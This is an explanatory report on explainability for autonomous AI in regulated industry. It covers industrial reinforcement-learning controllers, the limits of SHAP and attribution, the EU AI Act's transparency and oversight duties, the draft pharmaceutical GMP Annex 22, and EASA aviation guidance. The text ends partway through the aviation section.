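# Explainability requirements for autonomous AI in regulated industry, and the limits of SHAP and attention

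## Autonomous industrial decisions and what it means to explain one

In the regulation of industrial AI, explainability is the requirement that the people responsible for a plant, an aircraft or a medicine be able to reconstruct, understand and defend what an AI system decided. Conventional automation mostly meets this requirement because engineers wrote its rules and can reread them. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data, so no one wrote the rule behind a given decision. Firms that want to explain such a decision therefore use separate methods after the fact. Two of the best known are SHAP, which divides credit for an output among the inputs, and attention maps, which show how strongly one type of network mixed in information from each part of its input. The EU's AI Act and the rules for particular industries word the requirement differently. What would satisfy it depends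 on the kind of decision and on what the person asking means by "explain".

An autonomous decision is an action that an AI system selects and carries out without a person approving that particular action first. A person may still be watching and able to switch the system off.

### From advice to the valve

Most plants already run on layers of automation. The lowest layer consists of PID (proportional-integral-derivative) loops, which move a valve to keep a measured value, such as a temperature, close to a target called the set-point. Above them, advanced process control (APC) uses a mathematical model of the process to choose the set-points. According to a release by the Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2022) about its own product, AI can suggest set-points to an operator, enter set-points itself, or move the valve directly. The last two are autonomous decisions, whereas the first leaves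 the decision to the operator.

AI that only advises operators is still common. In *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* (2021), Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues, most of them researchers at the automation firm ABB, expected that machine learning would usually highlight information or recommend an action and leave the choice to a human. Evonik's chemical plants at Marl and Antwerp work roughly this way. According to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*, models that draw on more than a million pre-calculated simulations recommend operating conditions within seconds, and operators review the recommendations before acting. Daily steam use in one distillation process fell by 6% on average after operators got a dashboard of this kind in late 2024. At the Port Arthur refinery in Texas, a Honeywell assistant only forecasts problems. BIC Magazine's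 *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports that its warnings came an average of 12 minutes before the alarm, based on five forecast events.

In 2016, Google began using a system that recommended cooling settings for its data centres, which staff could apply or ignore. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) put the savings at around 40% of cooling energy, though *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recounts that critics later faulted that figure for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. The operators learned from the recommendations but found that carrying them out took too much work. By August 2018, the system applied its own settings. Gamble and Gao's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) describes how, every five minutes, the software took a snapshot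 from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and sent the best permitted combination to the site, where the local control system checked it again before applying it. Gamble and Gao reported savings of around 30%, and said that they had deliberately narrowed the range of permitted settings for safety, which meant saving less energy. A five-minute cycle produces 288 decisions a day, and nobody is going to read an explanation of each one.

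*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a cleaner measurement from two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The team, from DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane, alternated daily between an AI controller and Trane's rule-based one so that both faced similar weather. The AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, 2025) reports that a controller that learned from logged operating data saved 14–21% in a production data centre.

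The publicly documented case with the most detail on direct valve control is a distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan, which purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. The plant, formerly owned by JSR, now belongs to ENEOS Materials. PID and APC had never been able to control the column, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa trained a controller on a simulator of the plant. For six months, operators reviewed the controller's settings and typed in the ones they accepted, according to Control Global's Yokogawa-sponsored article *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The controller then ran the valves itself for 840 hours, from January 17 to February 21, 2022. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023, when Yokogawa (2023) reported that it used 40%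 less steam than manual control. That figure covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level, not steam use across the plant. The controller has now been in routine use for more than four years.

Larger installations have followed. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024) reports that an AI system has run a crude-oil distillation unit at ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery since January 2024, adjusting 13 valves at once on a unit with 930 sensors. In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated controllers were running acid-gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The first results, which were still under evaluation, showed 10–15% less use of amine (the absorbing chemical) and steam, and about 5% less use of power. The claims for Borouge's petrochemical site at Ruwais are weaker. WAM's *Borouge advances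 industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) reports a completed proof of concept and a potential efficiency gain of "up to 20 percent", not a measured one.

These numbers are good evidence that AI now moves valves in working plants. They are much weaker evidence of how much it saves, because nearly all of them come from companies that build, sell or operate the systems.

### Inside the controller

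In a hypothetical plant, a controller keeps a heat-producing reactor near 80 °C by adjusting a coolant valve. The controller reads two redundant temperature sensors, T1 and T2, which measure the same thing in case one fails, and one pressure sensor, P. In normal operation, T1 and T2 both read 80 °C, P reads 5 bar, and the valve is 40% open. One night, T1 and T2 both read 90 °C and P reads 6 bar. The controller opens the valve to 70%, and the shift supervisor asks why.

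Suppose the controller were a formula:

valve opening (%) = 40 + 2 × (T1 − 80) + 10 × (P − 5)

The calculation then shows the answer. Ten extra degrees added 20 points and one extra bar added 10, raising the total from 40 to 70.

A deep network does the same job in many small steps, using layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones. A modest network for the reactor, with two inner layers of 64 units, has 4,481 adjustable numbers. Anyone with the model file can recompute the 70% exactly, so in one sense nothing is hidden.

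But none of the 4,481 numbers means "too hot". Each of the 64 units in the first layer combines the T1 reading with T2 and P, and the next layer combines their outputs again through 4,096 connections. An engineer could also reorder the units within a layer, along with their connections, and the table of weights would look quite different while the valve moved in exactly the same way. The individual numbers are therefore a poor guide to the reason for a decision. Kotriwala and colleagues call such models black boxes because they give "negligible insight" into how they reach a detection or prediction, and full access to the weights does not change that.

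The cooling controller that Luo and colleagues built shows how difficult it is to explain a decision made by a full-scale working system. It used an ensemble of networks with the same design, each with different random starting weights and the training data in a different order, and measured uncertainty by the spread of their predictions. Each network turned 62 numbers into 25 predictions. The team retrained the networks every day, so an accurate explanation of one day's model might not hold for the next day's.

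Reinforcement learning adds a future goal. The controller receives an observation (for the reactor, the three readings) and takes an action (a valve opening). It then gets a reward, a number that scores the result, such as minus one point for each degree away from 80 °C and a small deduction for coolant use. The function from observations to actions is the policy. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a policy that computes the right airflow set-point from current conditions. Meta trained this policy offline on a simulator, since a policy that learned on live equipment might overheat it.

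Training aims at the expected return, the average over chance of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, suppose that opening the valve wide brings rewards of −5, −1 and −1, and opening it a little brings −2, −4 and −4. The returns are −6.71 and −8.84, so the wide opening wins although it looks worse at first. The reason for 70% thus includes a comparison with openings that the controller did not choose and temperatures that never occurred. Luo and colleagues dropped the discount and simply looked a fixed time ahead, partly because facility managers find that easier to understand.

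The controller compared actions explicitly. At each step it sampled 100,000 permitted actions, predicted the consequences of each, and discarded those likely to break a constraint. Usually it then took the action with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. Sometimes it explored instead, and uncertainty counted in an action's favour because trying the action would yield useful data. An operator who asked about a set-point chosen this way would need to know that the system was partly gathering data, which a ranking of the sensor readings would not show.

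Writers disagree on whether Google's data-centre system is reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) excludes it because no public primary source rules out ordinary predictive control, while Luo and colleagues say the core algorithm of their own reinforcement learning system is similar to Google's. The label matters little to someone who has to explain a setting, since both systems predict the effects of many candidate actions and choose among them. Algorithms that don't use deep learning can also be hard to understand. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) contrasts the Yokkaichi algorithm with deep-learning models, but the operators there were still puzzled.

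A language-model agent runs a large language model, a deep network that produces text piece by piece, in a loop. The model writes a plan, calls a software tool, reads the result and continues. In process plants, such agents have so far been used mainly for desk work. Processing Magazine's *Emerson advances industrial AI platform with new agentic capabilities* (2026), a vendor release, describes agents doing user-directed work in simulation and refinery-planning software. Agents often write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer or action. This text is itself an output of the network, so although it looks like the readable reason that other networks lack, it has to be tested to find out whether it matches the computation behind the action.

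### Four things called explaining

During the 35 days at Yokkaichi, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI. Plant staff recall in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that it was operating the valves in ways the operators had not thought of. An explanation for these operators could have been any of four things.

The explanation could have been a record of the readings at that minute, the valve positions, the model version, and who did what. The plant had software that logged the process data. With a complete log, an investigator could replay the night but would not learn why the policy produced those valve positions from those readings.

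An explanation of the odd valve movement could describe the mechanism that produced it. Suppose an engineer traced the policy and found that it moved the valve in response to falling outdoor temperature. This finding about the model would hold even if nobody had kept the night's readings, but the operator would still not know whether the movement was wise.

A justification gives reasons to think the decision was right. At this plant, engineers had checked the model before the test against past and live data for stability and product quality, and had asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. The existing interlocks, which block unsafe operations, stayed active. These checks and safeguards support letting the controller run, and they don't require knowing how the policy works internally.

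The operator may instead have wanted to know only whether to leave the AI running or stop it and go back to the normal control system, which the plant allowed at any time. One sentence can answer that correctly without giving a reason.

Vendors and engineers often confuse these meanings. Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among the benefits of its algorithm but does not define it. Control Global reports that the team at ENEOS Materials sent the model back for more training when its behaviour was difficult to explain. This is sensible engineering, but it selects for behaviour that experts can make sense of, and an expert's explanation of a valve movement may be chemically sound without describing what the policy computed. Even so, staff say that the finished controller performs operations "humans would never think of".

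Researchers distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how well it convinces a human reader, from its faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the model actually computed. The reactor example shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. A second controller could use the same formula with the average of T1 and T2 in place of T1. On the night in question, it would also open the valve to 70%, and "both thermometers were high" would sound equally convincing for either controller. But that explanation is false for the first, which never uses T2. If T1 sticks at 80 °C while the reactor is really at 90 °C and 6 bar, the first controller opens the valve to 50% and the second to 60%. The plausible explanation hides this difference, which matters because redundant sensors are there in case one fails.

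The stuck sensor example also shows that an explanation can be faithful without justifying the decision. "The valve went to 50% because T1 read 80 °C and the pressure was 6 bar" is an entirely faithful explanation of what the first controller did, but that decision still leaves the reactor short of coolant.

Anyone who is handed an explanation of the reactor's valve, whatever method produced it, can ask four questions:

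1. Is it faithful? If the controller used T1 alone, an account that credits both thermometers fails, however reasonable it sounds.
2. Is it stable? A second run of the same method, or a reading of 90.1 °C in place of 90.0 °C, should not produce a different story unless the controller itself behaves differently.
3. Can its reader use it? Kotriwala and colleagues point out that operators usually have to respond quickly, while process engineers have longer and know more theory, so an account that suits an accident investigator may be useless at the console.
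4. Does it justify the decision? That takes evidence about the plant as well as the model: that the sensors were sound, that 70% was a safe opening, and that the night's conditions lay inside the operating envelope, the range for which engineers had designed and tested the controller.

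## What the EU AI Act requires of industrial operators

Most duties in the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Such a system must have a technical file, logs, instructions that let the user interpret its outputs, and competent people in charge of it. None of these duties requires a reason for each decision. Article 86 gives a right to an explanation of an individual decision, but only to people the decision affects, and it excludes the safety systems of power grids, waterworks and gas networks. Many controllers like those now running chemical plants probably fall outside the high-risk class.

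The duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that "putting into service" includes supply for a firm's own use. A company that builds a controller for its own plant can therefore be both provider and deployer, in which case it has no separate provider to ask for the system's documentation.

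### What providers and deployers must produce

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation is for the national authorities that police products and for notified bodies, the organisations that certify products before sale. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, which include the general logic of the system, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise, the relevance of its parameters, the training data and the test results. For the reactor controller described earlier, the file would have to cover the reward used in training. The "rationale" mentioned in Annex IV is for design choices, so a complete file might still not answer the shift supervisor's question about the 70%.

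Article 12 requires the provider to build in automatic logging over the system's lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations where the system may present a risk, follow its performance after sale, and monitor it in use. Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider and the deployer to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so the provider of a system for a grid or a reactor has to work out which events to log.

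CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft from the European standards body, adds some of the missing detail. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail to verify that it ran as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. Such a reconstruction is a record in the sense used earlier, and need not reveal the mechanism behind any action. The draft counts as events both changes in sensor readings and expected changes that don't occur. That would cover the stuck thermometer, but only if someone had specified in advance that T1 should move with T2. Where a hazard could cause irreversible harm, logs must last until someone can identify and attribute the harm, which may take far longer than six months.

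The duty closest to explanation is in the European Commission's *Article 13*, the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026. The provider must write instructions for the deployer that cover, among other things, the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, the foreseeable risks, and how to collect and interpret the logs. The instructions must also do two things "where applicable": describe any technical capability of the system to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and give deployers information that enables them to interpret that output.

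The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide, treats explainability techniques as a way to help providers comply with these items. That is a reasonable way to build a system, but the Act doesn't require such techniques. A provider whose controller has no explanation function doesn't have to describe one. The opening paragraph of Article 13 is harder to avoid because it isn't qualified by "where applicable". It requires the system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A provider might meet this requirement with SHAP, or with a plain account of what each output means and when to distrust it. Article 13 also requires the information in the instructions to be correct, so a provider that presents an unfaithful attribution as the controller's reason may be worse off than one that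 offers no attribution.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to over-trust it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. For interpreting output, the article says to take "interpretation tools and methods" into account, which is the closest the Act comes to naming an explanation method. It doesn't mention SHAP or attention, or set a threshold that an explanation must meet. Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint overseers with the competence, training and authority to act. The deployer must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider if it appears to present a risk. Neither article requires a person to approve each action, so a controller that changes cooling settings every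 five minutes can comply. Experiments are needed to determine whether a person watching it would catch a mistake.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made using AI. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as employment. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person with similar seriousness, in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

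The Article 86 right to an explanation excludes systems listed in Annex III, point 2, which covers safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and to supply water, gas, heating and electricity. A household that loses power because a grid safety system disconnected its street cannot use Article 86 to find out why. A worker injured by an AI-guided machine cannot use it either if the AI is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product.

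It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. Article 86 is in Chapter IX of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) says that this summer's postponement covers only Chapter III. But the rule that determines which systems are high-risk is in Chapter III and does not apply until December 2027. A deployer who received a request today could reply that the law does not yet class any system as high-risk.

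EU data-protection law already gives people a related right to an explanation of automated decisions. In case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile-phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to produce the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

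The reactor equivalent of that suggestion would be "had T1 read 85 °C, the valve would have opened to 60%", which a supervisor could use. The words "actually applied" also make faithfulness part of the legal standard. But the judgment interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and a coolant valve involves no personal data, so the judgment gives a plant operator no right to an explanation of the plant's controller. It may still influence how courts read "meaningful" in Article 86.

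### Deadlines, existing systems and unfinished standards

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending regulation, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July, delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the legislation listed in Annex I. The reasons given in its preamble are late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the regulation.

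The Act will apply to a high-risk system that entered service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The preamble extends this exemption to further units of the same type and model. A firm that buys an unchanged model in 2029 may therefore have none of the Act's duties for high-risk systems if the first unit was lawfully on the market before the relevant date.

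The amending regulation does not define a "significant" change of design, so it is unclear whether a controller that keeps learning would lose the exemption. Luo and colleagues, for example, retrained their cooling networks every day, which changed the weights but not the layout. A provider could argue that such routine retraining is not a significant change, but an auditor could reply that the trained weights determine what the controller does. Firms that rely on the exemption would be wise to keep a copy of each model version, since otherwise they could not show how little had changed.

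A firm that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The main draft for explainability was prEN 18229-1, which once covered logging, transparency and human oversight together, according to its project record at ISS, the Serbian standards institute. The drafters have since split it, and prEN 18229-1 now covers only logging. CEN sent it out for comment on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish it on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first deadline. Transparency is now in prEN 18229-2, which CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists as a separate document. It is still a draft, so a product sold today as compliant with the European standard on AI transparency can comply only with a draft. Human oversight is in prEN 18229-3, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October 2026 as the end of public comment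 on it in Germany. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging, is further along. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that it had reached its final draft.

### Four systems under the classification rules

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. It may serve one of the uses in Annex III, or it may be a product, or the safety component of a product, covered by the legislation in Annex I, where that legislation requires an outside body to assess the product. The Commission published the draft in May, and Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, expects the final version by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines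 on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges. The law firm Cuatrecasas reads the draft as making a system's intended purpose decisive, so keeping a person in the loop would not exempt the system from high-risk classification.

Applied to four industrial systems, the rules give these results:

| System | Likely class | Duties and starting date | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
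| Grid safety controller | High-risk under Annex III, point 2 | Articles 11–14, 19 and 26, from 2 December 2027 | No |
| Chemical reactor controller | Usually not high-risk | None of these articles, unless it is a safety component of equipment that needs outside assessment; then all of them, from 2 August 2028 | No |
| Robot cell with AI that protects people | High-risk if the machinery needs outside assessment | Equivalent requirements under machinery law, by 2 August 2028 | No |
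| Shift allocation based on workers' behaviour or traits | High-risk under Annex III, point 4 | Articles 11–14, 19 and 26, from 2 December 2027 | Yes |

Most industrial cases depend on the definition of "safety component", which the July amendments rewrote. An AI system now counts as one if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only to optimise performance do not count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

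Suppose the grid controller disconnects lines before they overload. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) summarises the draft guidelines on such systems, which predate the new definition. The draft treats anomaly detection that monitors load distribution, grid stability or shutdown procedures as high-risk, but excludes software that forecasts demand to optimise the grid while other equipment handles safety. Under the draft, systems count as high-risk only if their operator is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive, so identical software could be high-risk at one company and not at another. Annex III does not mention designation, and a court might not accept that condition.

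Chemical production does not appear in Annex III, point 2, so the reactor controller can become high-risk only through product law. That could happen if a manufacturer sold a pressure vessel with an AI system that shuts it down before it bursts, and the vessel needed certification by a notified body. The controller in the example holds the reactor near 80 °C and limits coolant use, which looks like optimisation. But wrongly shutting the coolant valve on a heat-producing reactor is dangerous, so the exception for dangerous failures could still make the controller high-risk. That depends largely on whether separate interlocks would stop the reaction in time. The draft guidelines take a similar approach to gas pipelines, where an AI maintenance tool stays outside the high-risk class if the existing safety systems keep working independently. The plant would also have to show that its controller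 is a component of a regulated product, not just software added to a working site.

On that reasoning, the high-risk duties would probably not apply to a controller like the one at Yokkaichi, which ran with its interlocks active, if it operated in Europe. Its owner would still have to support the staff's AI literacy, as every provider and deployer must. Any stronger requirement to explain how the controller operates the valve would have to come from the plant's other safety rules or from the company itself.

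In the robot cell, a camera system slows the arm when somebody comes near. Until July, machinery was in Section A of Annex I, where the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The amending regulation moved it to Section B, where they do not. The Commission must now add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the Act and its provisions on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The manufacturer can therefore expect requirements on documentation, logs, transparency and oversight. The duties of the factory that runs the cell are less certain, because the Commission's list does not include Article 26. An AI system that only helped the arm pick parts faster would normally stay outside the high-risk class.

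The shift-allocation system carries the strongest duty to explain, although it moves no machinery. Annex III, point 4, covers AI that allocates tasks on the basis of individual behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors and evaluates workers. Software that gives night shifts to operators with low error rates is covered. It is less clear whether a scheduler that only matches vacancies with licences and availability is covered too. Before using a high-risk system, the employer must inform the workers concerned and their representatives. It must also tell workers that the system helps to make decisions about them. If the roster affects a worker seriously enough, Article 86 lets her ask what part the system played. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and the GDPR can provide it when no human takes part in the decision. Article 86 therefore matters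 most where a supervisor approves the software's roster.

If the same company developed both a roster system and the large language model it is built on, the July amendments put that company under the Commission's AI Office, which can order it to explain the system. This power does not cover grid safety controllers or AI in products under Annex I.

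## What medicines, aviation, nuclear and functional-safety rules require

A controller that falls outside the AI Act's high-risk class still has to satisfy its industry's rules, some of which go further than the Act. The draft European rules for medicines manufacturing name SHAP, and the European aviation regulator has set out in some detail who needs an explanation and when. Nuclear regulators and the engineers who write functional-safety standards have focused more on how to keep a plant safe when nobody can fully specify one of its components.

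### SHAP in a medicines factory

Medicines factories in the EU follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), rules on how to make, test and document a drug. In July 2025 the EU opened a three-month consultation on Annex 22, a proposed addition to its GMP guidelines that deals only with AI. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, a working group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted the annex with PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates.

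PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers machine-learning models in "critical" uses, those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these uses it allows only models that are both static (they stop learning before they enter service) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output). Models that don't meet both conditions, as well as generative AI and large language models, "should not be used in critical GMP applications". For less critical work, a firm may use a language model if qualified staff take responsibility for the suitability of its outputs.

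None of this excludes reinforcement learning as such, which the glossary lists as a kind of machine learning. A drug factory could in principle use the reactor controller described earlier if its policy were frozen and deterministic. The cooling controller that Luo and colleagues built would have more trouble because it retrains daily and takes exploratory actions.

A model can be deterministic without being explainable. The reactor network is deterministic, but nobody can tell from it why it produced a given output. Determinism does let an inspector rely on test results in production. If the model rejected a certain image of a vial in the test, it will reject the same image in production. A firm can make a language model close to deterministic by having it always pick the most probable next piece of text, but the draft would still bar it from critical uses because it excludes language models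 by name.

Only two of the draft's 33 numbered clauses deal with explainability. The first requires systems to record, during testing, the features in the test data that contributed to a particular classification or decision, such as rejecting a product. It says the firm should, "where applicable", use attribution techniques such as SHAP and LIME, or visual tools such as heat maps. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case and uses the simple model to explain that case. A heat map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the decision. The second clause requires the firm to review these features as part of approving the test results, to check whether the model relies on relevant ones.

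Suppose a camera system rejects cracked vials and classifies 99% of the test images correctly. Heat maps show that it mostly responds to a bright reflection on the conveyor, because nearly all the cracked vials in the data came from one line with a badly placed lamp. A reviewer who sees this can refuse approval despite the high accuracy. Attribution is worth using this way because it can find some faults before anybody relies on the model, even if it misses others. It is riskier to treat clean heat maps as proof that the model bases its decisions on cracks. Whether SHAP could support that conclusion depends on how it computes its values.

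The draft sets no standard for the attributions, so a firm doesn't have to show that they are faithful or that a second run would rank the features in the same order. The glossary defines a feature as a pattern in data that can be reduced to a simpler, higher-level representation. A crack fits that definition, but SHAP typically scores an image's pixels or patches, so the reviewer has to infer from a cluster of highly scored pixels that the model detected a crack.

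Once the model is in service, the draft requires the firm to control changes to it, monitor its performance and check that incoming data still fall within the range it was designed for, but does not require an attribution for each decision. An inspector who asks in March why the system rejected a batch in February could not rely on the explainability clauses to get an answer.

Most of the other clauses concern evidence that the model works. The firm must describe the intended use and the full range of inputs, keep test data away from the people who train the model, and set acceptance criteria in advance. The firm can't set these criteria below what its existing process already achieves, so it needs to know how well its human inspectors do now. The firm should also consider having the model answer "undecided" when its confidence is very low. All this is justification in the sense used earlier,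 and a firm could supply it for a model that nobody understands.

In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a case where checking outputs one at a time failed. A client had built a tool that proposed a risk class for each deviation (a departure from procedure). The quality team approved every classification, and each looked reasonable. Nobody noticed that one site never got a "high" until they compared several months of results by site. The tool had learned from data from a site that made sterile products, while this one did packaging. When it didn't find words such as "sterile", it scored the deviation low or medium, even though some of these deviations were high-risk.

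This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but the failure is believable. An explanation of each case might not have exposed it, because "no mention of sterility" sounds like a good reason to give a packaging problem a low score. The draft's clauses on subgroups would have offered better protection. They require test data from every subgroup and give geographical site as an example, so a proper test would have included the packaging site.

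Under the draft, a firm may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but it must then monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any manual process, and keep records. Depending on how critical the process is, this may mean reviewing every output, which Bhandari's client was already doing.

### The dispute over language models

Industry objected strongly to the exclusion of learning and probabilistic models. In its consultation comments, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) asked for all of these models, including language models, to be allowed in critical uses if a firm evaluates them rigorously and justifies their use based on risk. ISPE argued that dividing uses into critical and non-critical is too crude because risk comes in degrees, and that the draft does not make clear what a "direct impact" is. It also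 suggested other measures for generative models, such as the Brier score, which compares predicted probabilities with outcomes.

The complaint about definitions is fair, since that phrase determines the whole scope of the annex. The proposed measures are less satisfactory, because a Brier score describes a model at the time of measurement, and the performance of a model that keeps learning can change by the next day. A firm would need to keep measuring with new cases whose right answers it knew, and in drug manufacturing, finding the right answer may require a laboratory test.

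ISPE also wanted the annex to state what regulators expect and leave the "how" to firms. Naming SHAP looks like an obvious example of "how", but ISPE's line-by-line comments on the draft propose no change to the explainability clauses. Perhaps its members already use SHAP and don't mind, or perhaps the words "where applicable" reassured them.

By February 2026 the draft had attracted about 1,300 comments, according to meeting notes from EMA (2026). At that meeting, industry associations pressed for the use of language models in critical applications, and the regulators replied that they had no position yet. In May, Brendan Cuddy of EMA told Cell & Gene (2026) that the drafting group would have to decide whether the text could shift its focus from the distinction between deterministic and probabilistic models to the impact on the product.

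EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with an open session for experts and a closed one for the drafting group. The event page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, says that the agency is still considering the consultation results and wants evidence on guardrails, which are controls that block or flag bad outputs. EMA asked the experts how the annex could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models, what evidence would show that a guardrail works, and whether some critical decisions should be excluded because no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. The exclusion is therefore open for discussion, but EMA has not dropped it.

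EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists six topics for the open session, each led by a speaker from an industry association, although EMA had also invited academics and other regulators. The questions cover traceability and auditability, but not what explanation a language model should give. This leaves a gap if the exclusion is removed, because the explainability clauses concern the features behind a classification or decision. They fit a model that accepts or rejects vials much better than one that writes a batch report.

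Annex 22 has no final text yet. EMA said in February that it expected to publish one by the end of 2026, but Bhandari's autumn column still describes the annex as a consultation draft whose wording may change.

### An American warning about overreliance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no counterpart to the SHAP clause in its manufacturing rules, but in April 2026 it sent a warning letter criticising a drug maker's use of AI. In *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis took the letter as a sign of wider scrutiny. It noted that earlier FDA letters about AI had concerned whether software was itself a medical device, while this one concerned the use of AI in making medicines.

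FDA's letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) went to a small maker of homeopathic products in Michigan that had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records without properly reviewing the results. Inspectors also found that the firm had distributed drugs without first validating the manufacturing process. The owner replied that she hadn't known validation was legally required because the AI agent never told her. FDA recorded this as "overreliance on artificial intelligence" and said that if production resumed, an authorised member of the firm's quality unit would have to review and clear any output from an AI agent used for compliance work.

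In the letter, FDA relied on existing rules that make the quality unit responsible for procedures and specifications, and did not rule on explainability. No AI system was controlling production or releasing batches, and the inspectors had many other complaints, including insects in the building and products that the firm released without microbiological tests. An explanation from the agent would hardly have helped, because the worst error was an omission, and the owner would not have learned what was missing from an account of why the agent wrote what it did.

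### Aviation and the reader of an explanation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results, with an appropriate level of detail and at an appropriate time. The definition comes from a March 2024 concept paper, Issue 02 of EASA's guidance on machine learning. EASA describes the paper as a first set of objectives and not as definitive guidance, but it can apply the material to individual certification projects, so a manufacturer may have to deal with it before any regulation exists.

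EASA sorts AI systems into three levels. A Level 1 system assists a person. A Level 2 system works with a person as a team and may carry out decisions under that person's direction or supervision, so autonomous decisions begin within this level. Level 3 is advanced automation, where a person steps in only when alerted (3A) or nobody supervises (3B). Issue 02 covers only Levels 1 and 2. In it, EASA notes that some applicants have moved back towards knowledge-based AI, in which engineers write the rules, because of aviation's high safety standards.

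The guidance distinguishes two kinds of explainability. "Development and post-ops" explainability, covered in the chapter on assurance, is for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators. "Operational" explainability, covered in the chapter on human factors, is for end users such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

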